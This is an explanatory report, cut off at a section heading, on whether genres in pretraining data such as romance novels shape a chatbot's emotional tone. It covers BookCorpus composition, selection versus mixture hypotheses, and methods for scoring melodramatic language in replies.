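# How the genres in pretraining data shape a chatbot's emotional tone

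## The question, and how a chatbot gets its tone

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by working through an enormous collection of web pages, computer code, news, forum threads, encyclopedias and novels, including romance fiction. People tell chatbots about bereavements, quarrels and love affairs, and the emotional tone of the replies can be plain, warm or overwrought. Whether the novels affect that tone is an empirical question, and Google came close to asking it in 2016.

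In May 2016, news outlets reported that Google had fed 2,865 romance novels to a neural network. Andrew Dai, the software engineer in charge, found the Google app's answers "very factual" and hoped the work would give them "a more varied tone, or style, or register", according to CBS News' *Why Google's artificial intelligence is devouring romance novels*. Google chose the genre for its varied phrasing rather than its emotional content. Jason Freidenfelds, a Google communications manager, told Refinery29 (2016) that romance novels "tend to express the same ideas lots of different ways". They retell a few plots many times, so the network sees many wordings of the same event. Jezebel's *Romance Novels Are Training Google to Be Chattier* objected that mysteries and thrillers are just as repetitive.

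The number 2,865 also appears in the makers' description of BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published e-books that university researchers had gathered a little earlier. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) reproduces that description, which gives 11,038 books, 2,865 of them romance. The famous novels were therefore probably part of a larger collection, making up about 26 per cent of its titles. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015), which is most likely the paper behind the news story, has Dai among its authors and used the whole collection.

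Their network turned numerical codes into single sentences. Some of these sentences would suit a love story ("i want to be with you"), but the codes mostly captured sentence length and parts of speech. Sentences with very different moods, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar codes. Bowman and colleagues tested the network on predicting text, filling in missing words and classifying sentences. The experiment provides almost no evidence about tone, because they did not train a second network without the romance novels or give either the network or a reader a message from someone in distress.

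### From predicting text to answering a message

Suppose someone types: "My dog died this morning."

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in the corpus. It does not reward tact, or even answering a question. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that accurate prediction is still demanding, since a model continuing a story about two rival colleagues needs some representation of what each of them wants.

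Pretraining produces a base model. Given only the dog sentence, a base model continues whatever document the sentence seems to belong to. If that is a forum post, the next sentence could be about the empty basket in the kitchen. If it is a novel, the sentence might be dialogue, and the next one could describe the speaker's voice breaking. To get a reply instead, a user has to lay the text out as a dialogue, so that the most likely continuation is something an assistant would write. Marks and colleagues describe an early setup that did this by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's message.

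Post-training makes the behaviour dependable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, divides post-training into three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example dialogues, which might include a good answer to a bereaved owner. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same message, one marked better and one worse. If the people or programs doing the marking favour "I'm so sorry. What was she like?" over a paragraph about the stages of grief, the model becomes more likely to give that kind of reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes those that score well more likely. Developers vary these steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one model, Apertus 1.5 8B, that goes through reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a version of Olmo 3 that skips supervised fine-tuning.

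*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus, and describes a middle stage of intermediate size with more specialised text. A model therefore processes nearly all of its language before anyone has shown it how an assistant should talk to a person whose dog has died. But post-training comes last and aims directly at replies, so the larger size of the pretraining corpus doesn't show that pretraining sets the tone.

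### Register, genre, style

Dai's phrase "tone, or style, or register" combines terms that linguists distinguish. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, and analysts recognise it by how often certain words and constructions occur. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are dealing with each other directly, while news reports have few of them. Biber and Conrad stress in *Register, Genre, and Style* that registers differ in how often they use such features, so a single question mark can't identify a register, and an analyst needs many texts and a second register to compare them with. A reply to the dog message could be in the register of conversation ("Oh no, I'm so sorry. Were you with her?") or of instructions ("Keep the body cool and call your vet today").

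A genre is a conventional category of whole texts. A condolence letter, for example, has a salutation, some words about the dead and a closing formula, each of which may occur only once. The romance novel is also a genre, and a happy ending is one of its conventions. A three-sentence chatbot reply cannot be a romance novel, but it can use language that is common in romance novels, which is the possibility at issue here. Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period and have no basis in the situation. A friend's habit of answering bad news drily, or of quoting poetry, is a matter of style in this sense.

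Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, treats register and genre as two views of the same text, but argues that there is no literary register, only literary styles and genres, because imaginative writing depends on originality. On this view, the phrase "the register of romance fiction" is a mistake. That may be fair for a single novel, but the average frequencies of linguistic features can still be measured across a few thousand novels, whatever each author intended, and pretraining exposes a model to such averages over many texts.

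This report uses the narrower notion of emotional register, which is the measurable pattern of which emotions a text expresses, how intensely, and through which words and constructions. For example, one reply to the dog message might be "I'm so sorry. That's an awful start to a day." Another might be "My heart is absolutely shattered for you! No pain on earth compares to this." Both are conversational and express sorrow, but the second has an intensifier, a bodily sign of emotion, an exclamation mark and an absolute claim. Text that scores high on a stated list of such features counts as melodramatic language.

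Romance fiction is only partly melodramatic. In NPR's *Google Feeds Its AI Engine Formulaic Romance Novels To Improve Emotional Intelligence* (2016), the presenters read from two of the novels. In *Fatal Desire*, a woman sees a stranger and loses her breath "as if a fist had slammed into her rib cage". In *Jacked Up*, a man responds to a rejection by saying, "Like you said, I understand. Work is hard." A model could learn either style from romance novels, so counting them gives at best a rough estimate of how much melodrama a corpus contains.

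### Three hypotheses

An idealised formula helps to keep the candidate explanations apart. Let m be the user's message, r a reply, and g a kind of text in the corpus. A good predictor trained on a mixed corpus should behave roughly as if

p(r | m) = Σ p(g | m) · p(r | m, g), summed over g, where p(g | m) ∝ p(m | g) · p(g)

The last term, p(g), is the genre's share of the training tokens, counting repeats. The term p(m | g) measures how typical such a message is of that genre.

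On the *mixture hypothesis*, genre shares set the default tone and post-training leaves it largely in place. Even then, a genre's influence is not proportional to its share. In an invented example, romance supplies 1 per cent of the tokens and pet forums 0.1 per cent, but sentences like the dog message are fifty times as frequent per token in the forums. The forums then carry 83 per cent of the two sources' combined weight and romance 17 per cent. Doubling the romance share raises its weight to 29 per cent. There is some indirect evidence that shares matter. *Register Always Matters* (2025) found that the registers in the pretraining data of small models affect their benchmark scores, and that certain combinations did better than the full uncurated data. Those benchmarks measure accuracy, however, which can change without any change in how a model consoles people.

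The *selection hypothesis* is that pretraining supplies a range of tones and post-training selects among them. In the formula, post-training changes the weights p(g | m) and mostly leaves p(r | m, g) alone. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give the fullest statement of the hypothesis, though they write about characters rather than genres. In their account, a pretrained model can simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant on this view as a composite of fragments from many speakers, with values inherited from whatever the fragments contain.

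*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity when it wrote as, for example, a rude character with its activity when it did not. The difference is a direction, and adding that direction back while the model writes makes the output ruder. Such directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pretraining and still worked on the finished chat model. (*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models also encode emotion about as well as instruction-tuned ones.) The persistence of these directions is good evidence that post-training reuses representations formed in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about tone, because the four traits tested were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, and because steering a model towards a trait does not show where its default tone came from.

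Marks and colleagues also point to emotional language that nobody seems to have trained models to produce, such as the panic that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed while playing Pokémon. They know of nothing in the post-training of Anthropic's Claude models that would directly reward such expressions. But raters who like warm replies could still reward emotional language indirectly, without anyone having planned it.

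The *construction hypothesis* holds that post-training creates the tone largely by itself, and that the resulting replies need not resemble any part of the pretraining mixture. Anthropic is unsure how long the persona account will hold, because longer and more intensive post-training might make models less persona-like. *Open Character Training (2025)* is consistent with the construction hypothesis but does not establish it. The paper trained 11 personas into three released models, using a written constitution for each persona, preference pairs, and synthetic text generated by the model about its own character. If one model can take on all 11 characters, genre shares cannot permanently fix its tone. But post-training could produce the same result by selecting among existing characters, provided that all 11 were already in the model's repertoire.

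The hypotheses come apart when someone changes one stage and holds the other fixed.

| Intervention | Mixture | Selection | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the romance share; same post-training | Replies to the dog message grow more melodramatic | Default tone barely moves | No change |
| Remove romance and similar fiction; same post-training | Replies grow plainer | Default barely moves unless it drew on that fiction; melodrama on request gets worse | No lasting change |
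| Same base model; two different post-training sets | Both chatbots stay near the base model's tone | Tones diverge after few examples, and the base model can already produce each | Tones diverge, and may include some the base model cannot produce |

Selection and construction are the hardest pair to separate, because a base model can produce many tones, and a tester who fails to find one can always suspect that a different prompt would have brought it out. Mixed cases are also likely. For example, the share of each genre in the pretraining data might determine the tone of the base model's replies but matter very little after preference tuning.

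### Why presence is not influence

Finding romance novels in a corpus does not favour any of the three. A genre with a large share may carry little weight for a given message, as the invented figures showed. Melodramatic language also comes from song lyrics, fan fiction, sympathy cards, and forum posts by heartbroken people. A chatbot's phrase "my heart is shattered for you" could come from any of these sources or from a rater's preference.

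Training on a genre can also fail to produce the expected output. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, describes an AI-Fiction Paradox, in which developers train models on thousands of novels and have taken large legal risks to obtain them, yet the models write fiction poorly. Elkins cites a study of 11,800 stories by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, most of which followed a single plot, in which somebody in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. A reviewer of *Death of an Author*, a largely AI-written novella from 2023, noticed an "eerie placidity" even at alarming moments. If a model's output simply reflected the share of fiction in its training data, these stories should have been more dramatic.

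The examples are old for this field, and the paradox may no longer hold for stronger models. Still, one clear case of a genre that is in the training data but missing from the output is enough to show that a model's output can't be inferred from its corpus alone. It is less certain how far this applies to conversation, because writing a story is a different task from answering a bereaved stranger. A model that writes a murder scene with little emotion might still be effusive when a user's dog dies.

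Elkins offers several possible explanations for the flatness. Post-training may suppress conflict and risk, web text makes up a growing share of the corpus, and the architecture makes a model write forwards, while a plot depends on details whose importance shows only later. To support the post-training explanation, Elkins reports that GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models, produced distinctive authorial voices after fine-tuning on single authors. But, as Elkins acknowledges, those experiments used specialised data and custom sampling settings, whereas the later studies mostly gave generic prompts to standard chat interfaces. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show which of them flattened the prose.

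## How to measure the emotional register of a text

One reviewer found an "eerie placidity" in *Death of an Author*, but another reader might have called the same pages restrained. A study of tone needs a measure that two people can apply to thousands of texts and get nearly the same results. Linguists have had such a method for register in general since the 1980s. It counts features of a text, standardises the counts and adds them up. Those features don't measure emotional intensity, but the same steps work just as well with features that do.

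### Multidimensional analysis, step by step

The linguist Douglas Biber developed multidimensional analysis to compare spoken and written English. The method relies on linguistic features occurring together in groups. A text with many instances of "I" and "you" usually also has many contractions and questions, and relatively few long nouns. If a handful of these groups account for most of the differences between texts, an analyst can replace dozens of feature counts with a few scores.

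The first step is to choose the features. Biber's 1988 list has 67, including past-tense verbs, contractions, hedges and several kinds of relative clause. A program labels each word with its part of speech and counts the features. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used a free program, pybiber, in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* One of their corpora already had part-of-speech labels, but they relabelled it with the same software as the rest because a difference between labelling programs can look like a difference in style.

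The analyst then converts the counts to rates in order to compare texts of different lengths, provided that none is very short. For example, nine contractions in a 600-word text give a rate of 15 per 1,000 words.

Rates still can't be added together, because nouns run to a couple of hundred per 1,000 words and hedges to a few, so the nouns would swamp everything else. The analyst therefore standardises each rate against a reference corpus:

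z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the text's rate for a feature, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature across the texts in the reference corpus. If contractions average 10 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 5, the text with 15 has a z of 1. The result depends heavily on the reference corpus, since a reply that is emotional compared with news reports can be cool compared with love letters. Nieth and colleagues kept chatbot prose out of their reference corpus by using only human texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

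The next step is factor analysis, a statistical technique that starts from the correlations between all pairs of features and looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could produce them. Each feature has a loading on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, that measures how closely the two are related. The number of factors to keep is partly a matter of judgement. Lancaster University instructs users of its online tool to plot the factors in order of importance and look for the point where the curve levels off. The tool then ignores loadings between −0.35 and 0.35. An analyst names each factor after deciding what the features listed under it have in common, so a label such as "narrative" is an interpretation.

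The last step turns each factor into a dimension on which any text can have a score:

dimension score = (sum of z for features with positive loadings) − (sum of z for features with negative loadings)

Some versions, including the one Nieth and colleagues describe, also weight each feature by its factor loading. A new study can skip the factor analysis and reuse Biber's dimensions, which makes its scores comparable with decades of earlier work.

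### Why the standard dimensions miss intensity

Biber's first dimension runs from involved to informational. Involved texts have more contractions, present-tense verbs, first- and second-person pronouns, questions beginning with "what" or "why", and verbs of thinking and feeling. Informational texts have more nouns, long words, prepositions, and adjectives placed before nouns, and a more varied vocabulary. The second dimension runs from narrative to non-narrative. Narrative texts have more past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns, perfect forms ("had gone"), and verbs of saying. Biber and Egbert report in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* that closely similar dimensions appear in nearly every study of this kind, across many languages and areas of discourse.

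The involved dimension is a poor measure of emotion, because only two of its 28 features have much to do with strength of feeling. These are emphatics and amplifiers, words like "really" and "totally". *Dimensions of English* does describe the involved end as affective, but also as interactional and generalised. A calm sentence such as "I don't know, what do you think?" can therefore be highly involved. "Grief tore through the silent rooms of the old house" is overwrought, but its three nouns, two prepositions and two adjectives before nouns place it nearer to an encyclopedia entry than to a chat.

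The narrative dimension is no better at measuring emotion. "He had parked the car, and he told her the shop was shut" would score high on it, while "My heart is breaking" would not. Romance novels and thrillers probably both score high, and for the same reasons. A chatbot's score on either dimension could therefore change a lot without the chatbot becoming more or less emotional.

### Counting feeling

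Linguists use *stance* to mean how people express their attitudes, feelings and judgements, and how committed they are to what they say. In *Styles of stance in English*, Biber and Finegan (1989) counted stance markers in 500 texts of mostly British speech and writing. Ten of their twelve categories concern certainty, doubt, possibility and the like. The other two are emphatics and affect markers, which are adverbs, verbs and adjectives of feeling ("sadly", "dread", "thrilled"). They then used a statistical procedure to group texts with similar profiles into six styles. One of these, "Emphatic Expression of Affect", is about the closest category to melodrama in this literature. However, the affect markers include no nouns, so "there are tears in my eyes" would not count as affect.

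The omission matters because some texts express attitude almost entirely through vocabulary. *Lexis and grammar as complementary discourse systems for expressing stance and evaluation* compared opinion blogs, reviews and sales descriptions on the web. The sales descriptions had fewer grammatical markers of stance than most web registers but more evaluative words, while the blogs and reviews showed the opposite pattern. Someone who counted only grammatical markers could therefore mistake a gushing advertisement for a neutral one.

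Emotion word lists deal with vocabulary directly. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, for example, links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions such as fear, anger and sadness, and a program simply counts the matches. This is cheap and easy to check, and it goes wrong in predictable ways:

- *Negation.* "You don't need to feel guilty" counts as guilt.
- *Irony.* "Wonderful, the vet is closed too" counts as joy.
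- *Quoted or attributed feeling.* "You said you were devastated" counts as devastation, although the speaker has only repeated what someone else felt. Chatbots often reflect a user's feelings back in this way, so the error could be a large one.
- *Topic.* "Died", "cremation" and "burial" count as sadness even in a purely practical reply.

Ratings of valence and arousal replace the named emotions with two scales, one for how pleasant a word is and one for how intense it is. Volunteers rate thousands of words one at a time, and a text's score is usually the average over its words. The arousal scale is meant to capture intensity, which the involved dimension does not, but averaging over a whole reply dilutes the few words that set its tone, and the raters saw each word without context. Melodramatic grief also uses quiet words. Most people would probably give "silence" a low arousal rating, although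 "an endless, howling silence" is intense.

Sentence classifiers can, in principle, take context into account. GoEmotions is a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that Google researchers had people label with 27 emotions or as neutral, and a model trained on it can label any new sentence. Reddit comments are short, informal and mostly written in the first person, whereas a novel may spread one feeling over a page of description. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapted a GoEmotions classifier to literary text and used it on short stories. With the labels merged into broad families of emotion, the classifier's agreement with human labels was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It under-counted high-arousal feeling equally in stories by people and by models, so its errors should shrink a difference between the two rather than create one.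 A sample of replies to bereaved dog owners would have to be checked by hand before assuming that the same holds for them.

Another limitation is that Li and colleagues' labels record which emotion a sentence expresses, but not how it is expressed. "I'm so sorry" and "my heart is absolutely shattered" could both be labelled as sadness. Their figures for human stories show the problem. They measured emotional intensity by combining sentences labelled as conflict, surprise or curiosity. These made up about 41 per cent of sentences in stories from *The New Yorker*, compared with 26.5 per cent in stories from guided writing workshops and 23 per cent on StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. This makes sense as a measure of narrative tension, but if it measured melodrama, *The New Yorker* would be nearly twice as melodramatic as amateur fiction, which is hard to believe.

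### What is distinctive about romance fiction

Studies of romance novels are a sensible place to look for the source of a chatbot's emotional tone. *On Character Perception and Plot Structure of German Romance Novels*, by Konle, Hilger and Jannidis, covers 950 short romances of the kind sold at German newsagents. Annotators marked phrases in 15 of them where the heroine notices the man's character or body, feels an emotion, or is physically drawn to him. The researchers then trained a language model to mark the rest. Novels from the publisher Cora, which represent the genre's more modern form, stood out for their attention to bodies and for a plot reduced to the couple's relationship. Cora mostly translates and shortens books by its parent company, Harlequin, so the finding probably applies to a good deal of English-language romance too.

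On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.83 for perceptions of the man's body and only 0.43 for the heroine's emotions. They disagreed mainly about which passages contained an emotion, even though the instructions limited them to emotions that the text names outright, and rarely about whether the emotion was positive or negative. Bodily description is evidently easier to count than feeling. However, bodily signs of emotion, such as a racing pulse, are not quite the same as descriptions of a man's appearance, and the closest category to them, physical attraction, reached 0.61.

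Findings on individual words come from a study of popular romances on Smashwords, the self-publishing site that also supplied BookCorpus. Interviewed in White's *Decoding the Language of Love* (2018), the psychologist Kate Blackburn said that readers were drawn to "chuckle" and "moan", and also mentioned "kiss", "sensation", "growl", "mouth" and "grin". Men's bodies appeared more often than women's. These words are common in popular romances by women, but it would take a comparison corpus to show whether they are distinctive of romance, since thrillers may use "grin" just as often.

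Longer patterns should distinguish registers better than single words do. In *Exploring the 'language of intimacy' in English and French romance novels*, Novakova, Kraif and Gymnich (2025) searched for constructions that recur more often than chance would predict. They found enough to speak of a "language of intimacy" specific to the genre, with differences between the English and French novels. A construction here is a frame with slots, such as the invented example "his [body part] brushed her [body part]", so searching for one catches phrases that no word list would contain.

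A study of romance fiction's influence on a chatbot needs two word lists, one for signs of the genre and one for melodrama. Most of the grins, growls and brushing hands that signal romance fiction aren't melodramatic, and melodramatic phrases such as shattered hearts aren't specific to romance. The romance list will still have gaps. Konle and colleagues note that around half of the German booklets for women have no erotic content, so counting "moan" would miss much of the genre.

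Romance novels may also contain less openly declared feeling than one would assume. *The Magic Carpet Ride*, a study of stance markers in three types of romantic novel, compares them with Biber and Finegan's analysis and describes the earlier results for romantic fiction as surprising. A novel usually attaches feelings to a character in the third person ("her breath caught"), while a chatbot would have to say "my breath caught" or "it must have taken your breath away". A search pattern tied to "her" would therefore find many matches in the novels and almost none in the replies.

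### A feature list for melodramatic language

The list below combines emphatics from the stance literature, words from emotion lexicons and the bodily language of romance fiction. It also includes exclamation marks and absolute claims, which none of these covers well.

| Feature | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Intensifiers | "so", "really", "absolutely", "completely" and similar words that strengthen a word of feeling or judgement | "so" meaning "therefore"; "Really?" as a question |
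| Extreme emotion words | words on a fixed list for feeling at its limit, such as "shattered", "agony", "howling" | "sad", "sorry", "hard"; a shattered window |
| Bodily signs of emotion | an expression in which a body shows or suffers a feeling: "tears in my eyes" | "keep the body cool" |
| Absolute claims | a clause that puts a feeling or a loss beyond comparison or end: "nothing will ever fill it" | "nothing is open today" |
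| Exclamation marks | each one | those inside a quotation of the user's own words |

Coders should count an expression once under each heading it fits, so "my heart is shattered" counts as both a bodily sign and an extreme emotion word. They should not count negated expressions. Feelings that the speaker attributes to the other person ("you must be in agony") go in a separate column, because a chatbot exaggerating its own sorrow is different from one exaggerating the user's. Two people should code the same sample without knowing which model wrote which reply. Konle and colleagues found low agreement for emotions, so the researchers should report agreement for each feature separately.

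A program can count exclamation marks and, with a few errors, intensifiers. Identifying absolute claims requires a human reader or a language model with written instructions. If researchers use a model, they have to check its labels against those of human coders.

Adding the five features together assumes that they rise and fall together, which may be false. A chatbot could use many exclamation marks in cheerful replies without ever mentioning tears. A factor analysis of several thousand texts would test the assumption, and if exclamation marks correlated with cheerful greetings instead of the other features, they should come off the list. Until someone runs that test, the total is a convenient index, and the separate scores deserve as much attention.

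### Three replies, scored

Here are three invented replies to "My dog died this morning", each exactly 40 words long.

*Plain:* "I'm sorry to hear that. If your dog died at home, your vet can arrange a cremation or explain the rules on burial. It's best to keep the body cool until then. Would you like help with what to ask when you call?"

*Sympathetic:* "I'm so sorry. Losing a dog is really hard, and it makes sense if today feels strange and empty. You don't have to do anything yet. Would you like to tell me about your dog, or what happened this morning?"

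*Melodramatic:* "Oh, my heart is absolutely shattered for you! No pain on earth compares to losing a soul who loved you so completely. I have tears in my eyes, and my chest aches. Nothing will ever fill that endless, howling silence!"

In a 40-word text, each occurrence amounts to 25 per 1,000 words. The sympathetic reply has two intensifiers ("so" and "really"), or 50 per 1,000. Suppose a reference corpus of human replies to bad news, also about 40 words each, averages 25 per 1,000 with a standard deviation of 25. Then z = (50 − 25) / 25 = 1. The table shows the same calculation for the other features. Its last rows score the same replies on just three of the features in Biber's involved dimension. All the reference figures are invented, so the scores are too.

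| Feature | Reference mean (SD) per 1,000 words | Plain: count, z | Sympathetic: count, z | Melodramatic: count, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifiers | 25 (25) | 0, −1.0 | 2, 1.0 | 3, 2.0 |
| Extreme emotion words | 5 (12.5) | 0, −0.4 | 0, −0.4 | 2, 3.6 |
| Bodily signs of emotion | 5 (12.5) | 0, −0.4 | 0, −0.4 | 3, 5.6 |
| Absolute claims | 5 (12.5) | 0, −0.4 | 0, −0.4 | 2, 3.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 10 (20) | 0, −0.5 | 0, −0.5 | 2, 2.0 |
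| **Melodrama score (sum)** | | **−2.7** | **−0.7** | **16.8** |
| Contractions | 25 (25) | 1, 0.0 | 2, 1.0 | 0, −1.0 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 100 (50) | 5, 0.5 | 5, 0.5 | 6, 1.0 |
| Nouns | 175 (50) | 8, 0.5 | 5, −1.0 | 8, 0.5 |
| **Involvement score (contractions + pronouns − nouns)** | | **0.0** | **2.5** | **−0.5** |

The melodramatic reply scores far higher on melodrama than the other two. The sympathetic reply scores highest on involvement, but the plain and melodramatic replies are almost level, because nouns lower the involvement score and the melodramatic reply uses many of them ("hearts", "tears", "eyes", "chests"). A researcher who relied on the involvement score would conclude that the plain and melodramatic replies were in much the same register.

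The melodrama score is a poor measure of sympathy. The plain and sympathetic replies differ by 2.0 points, entirely because of the two intensifiers. The invitation to talk about the dog, which a bereaved owner might value most, adds nothing to the score. That is correct for a measure of melodrama, but it means that both kind and cold replies can score low.

### How many replies to pool

Scores for single replies are fragile. Adding an exclamation mark after "I'm so sorry" moves the sympathetic reply from −0.7 to about 0.6. Liimatta, in *Text length and short texts*, treats this as a general difficulty of corpus linguistics, since a short text has too few words to give meaningful frequencies. *Stylometry for Noisy Medieval Data* (2020) left out texts of under 1,000 words, calculated the minimum text length that each remaining feature needed, and dropped any feature whose minimum exceeded the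 length of the shortest text. The 1,000-word cutoff is 25 times the length of a 40-word reply, so the only remedy is to pool many replies.

The number of replies needed depends on how rare the feature is. If a chatbot mentions bodily signs of emotion at a true rate of 5 per 1,000 words, a 40-word reply contains 0.2 of them on average, and about 82 replies in 100 contain none. If occurrences are independent, the standard error of an estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1/√k, where k is the number of occurrences. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes 100 occurrences, which means 4,000 words, or 100 replies of this length, for intensifiers at 25 per 1,000 words, and 20,000 words, or 500 replies, for bodily signs.

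Nieth and colleagues put the minimum for stable features at 400 tokens, or roughly ten of these replies. That is reasonable for a method based largely on common grammatical features such as pronouns and past-tense verbs. But ten replies would contain only about two bodily signs, and that count would have a standard error of around 70 per cent.

Comparing two chatbots takes a calculation of its own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two true rates, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each chatbot needs about

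n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

thousand words, where r₁ and r₂ are the rates per 1,000 words. If training on more romance raised the rate of bodily signs from 5 to 7.5, a researcher would need about 15,700 words from each chatbot, or some 390 replies. A rise from 5 to 5.5 would take about 8,200 replies from each. Small effects of pretraining data on tone could easily exist and escape a study that collects a few dozen conversations.

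These sample sizes are minimums, because melodramatic features are not independent. A reply that mentions tears is more likely to mention an aching chest as well. In the invented reference corpus, the standard deviation for bodily signs is 12.5, but it would be 11.2 if they occurred independently. The variance is therefore 1.25 times as large, which raises the required sample from 390 replies to about 490. Replies to the same message also resemble one another, so 490 replies to the dog message would mostly measure how a chatbot responds to the death of a dog. It is better to collect a few replies to each of many messages, and to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole messages rather than single replies.

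The share of replies that mention a tear can also rise just because a chatbot has become wordier, since a 200-word reply has five times as many chances to mention one as a 40-word reply. Researchers can avoid this by pooling all the replies and counting mentions per word, or by comparing only replies of about the same length. They should also compare the same part of each text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) found that even in texts written by people, later parts scored 1.5 points lower on the involved dimension than the first 500 words.

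Finally, an average over pooled replies can hide the cases that matter. Suppose a chatbot gives nineteen out of twenty bereaved owners the plain reply and one the melodramatic reply. Its average melodrama score is about −1.7, lower than that of a chatbot that always gives the sympathetic reply. A study should therefore report how the scores are spread, and in particular how many replies score far above the rest.

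## How to find out which genres a training corpus contains

Testing the mixture hypothesis requires an estimate of p(g), a genre's share of the training tokens. This share is hard to measure because web pages carry no genre labels and the labels on book collections can mislead. BookCorpus, which Google used in its romance-novel experiment, is the best-documented case, but even there the usual figure for romance is probably too low.

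### Counting the romance novels in BookCorpus

The makers of BookCorpus took only Smashwords books of more than 20,000 words. The writers apparently chose the genre labels themselves. Bandy and Vincent obtained the files and found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 reported. Of these, 4,255 appeared once, 2,101 twice, 741 three times, and 88 four or five times. The copies seem to exist because the collection had one folder per genre, and a book listed as both romance and young adult went into both folders. One novel was complete in the "New Adult" and "Young Adult" folders, but the romance folder had only about the first 30 per cent.

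The 26 per cent usually given for romance counts only the files in the romance folder, and many of those books probably have further copies cross-listed in other folders. The romance folder has 2,880 files, which is 26.1 per cent of all files. A folder can't contain two files with the same name, so these should be 2,880 different books, or 40 per cent of the 7,185 different books in the collection. If romance novels had as many copies as other books on average, they would also make up 40 per cent of the files. Their share of the files could be as low as 26 per cent, if no romance novel had a second copy, or as high as 61 per cent, if romance novels were the most-copied books.

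Counting files also ignores their length. Bandy and Vincent found 98 empty files and 655 that fell short of the 20,000-word minimum. A leftover 1.12-gigabyte file, which appears to contain the text of the whole romance folder, allows a rough check. At about 5.5 bytes per word, it holds roughly 200 million words, a quarter of the 812 million in the separate files. That is close to romance's share of the files, so romance novels were about as long as the other books, and the file count is a fair substitute for a word count.

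The labels are less reliable. BookCorpus has a separate folder of 600 vampire books, so a vampire love story that its author listed only under vampires doesn't count as romance. The share of romance also varies between collections. It is 18 per cent in BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 replica that became part of the Pile, an open training corpus, and 16 per cent among the books that Smashwords listed publicly in April 2021.

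Researchers used BookCorpus to train Google's BERT, OpenAI's early GPT models, and successors to BERT such as RoBERTa and XLNet. These models date from the late 2010s and are mainly of historical interest here. Current models depend overwhelmingly on text from the web, as *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) points out, and that text does not come sorted by genre.

### How a web page gets a register label

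Labelling web pages by genre requires categories that people can recognise. Biber, Egbert and Davies, in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, collected 48,571 pages through Google searches for common three-word sequences such as "is not the". They paid 908 people 11 cents a page to classify them, and four people rated each page. When raters in pilot tests had to name a page's register directly, agreement was sometimes below 50 per cent.

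The researchers therefore switched to a series of simpler questions. Raters first decided whether a page was originally speech or writing, and then whether a written page was a discussion between several people. If it wasn't, they chose its main purpose, such as narrating events, giving information or expressing an opinion. Finally, they chose a specific register, such as a news report or a short story. For example, raters would classify a man's account of his dog's last week as a narrative written by one person, and would probably call it a personal blog. If half the page gave his views on vets, some raters might choose narrative and others opinion. When the same split recurs across many pages, Biber and colleagues treat it as a hybrid register.

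At least three of the four raters agreed on the general category of 69 per cent of pages and the specific register of 51 per cent. The resulting collection is called the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE).

Human raters can't label billions of pages, so Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, trained a classifier on CORE and similar collections in other languages. Their version of the CORE scheme has nine main registers and 16 subregisters. The classifier gives each of the 25 labels a probability, and a page receives every label whose probability reaches a threshold. Suppose a page gets 0.62 for narrative and 0.45 for opinion. At a threshold of 0.4 it is a hybrid, at 0.5 it is only narrative, and at 0.7 it has no label. Henriksson and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and kept the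 one whose results best matched human labels. For English, the threshold is 0.4.

The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the proportion of assigned labels that are correct with the proportion of correct labels that the classifier found. Scores levelled off at 77 to 80 per cent for every model they used. They rose above 90 per cent when the researchers removed pages with uncertain labels, which suggests that ambiguous pages, rather than a weak classifier, limited the scores. Removing these pages doesn't help someone estimate the composition of a corpus, though, because they are part of the training data too.

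Long fiction is also a problem because the classifier processes only the first 512 tokens of a page, or a few hundred words. That is enough for most news reports, but a novel posted online may begin with a copyright notice or a note from the author, as many BookCorpus files do. The label then depends on that opening text, although the model trains on the whole novel.

### Fiction inside the "Narrative" label

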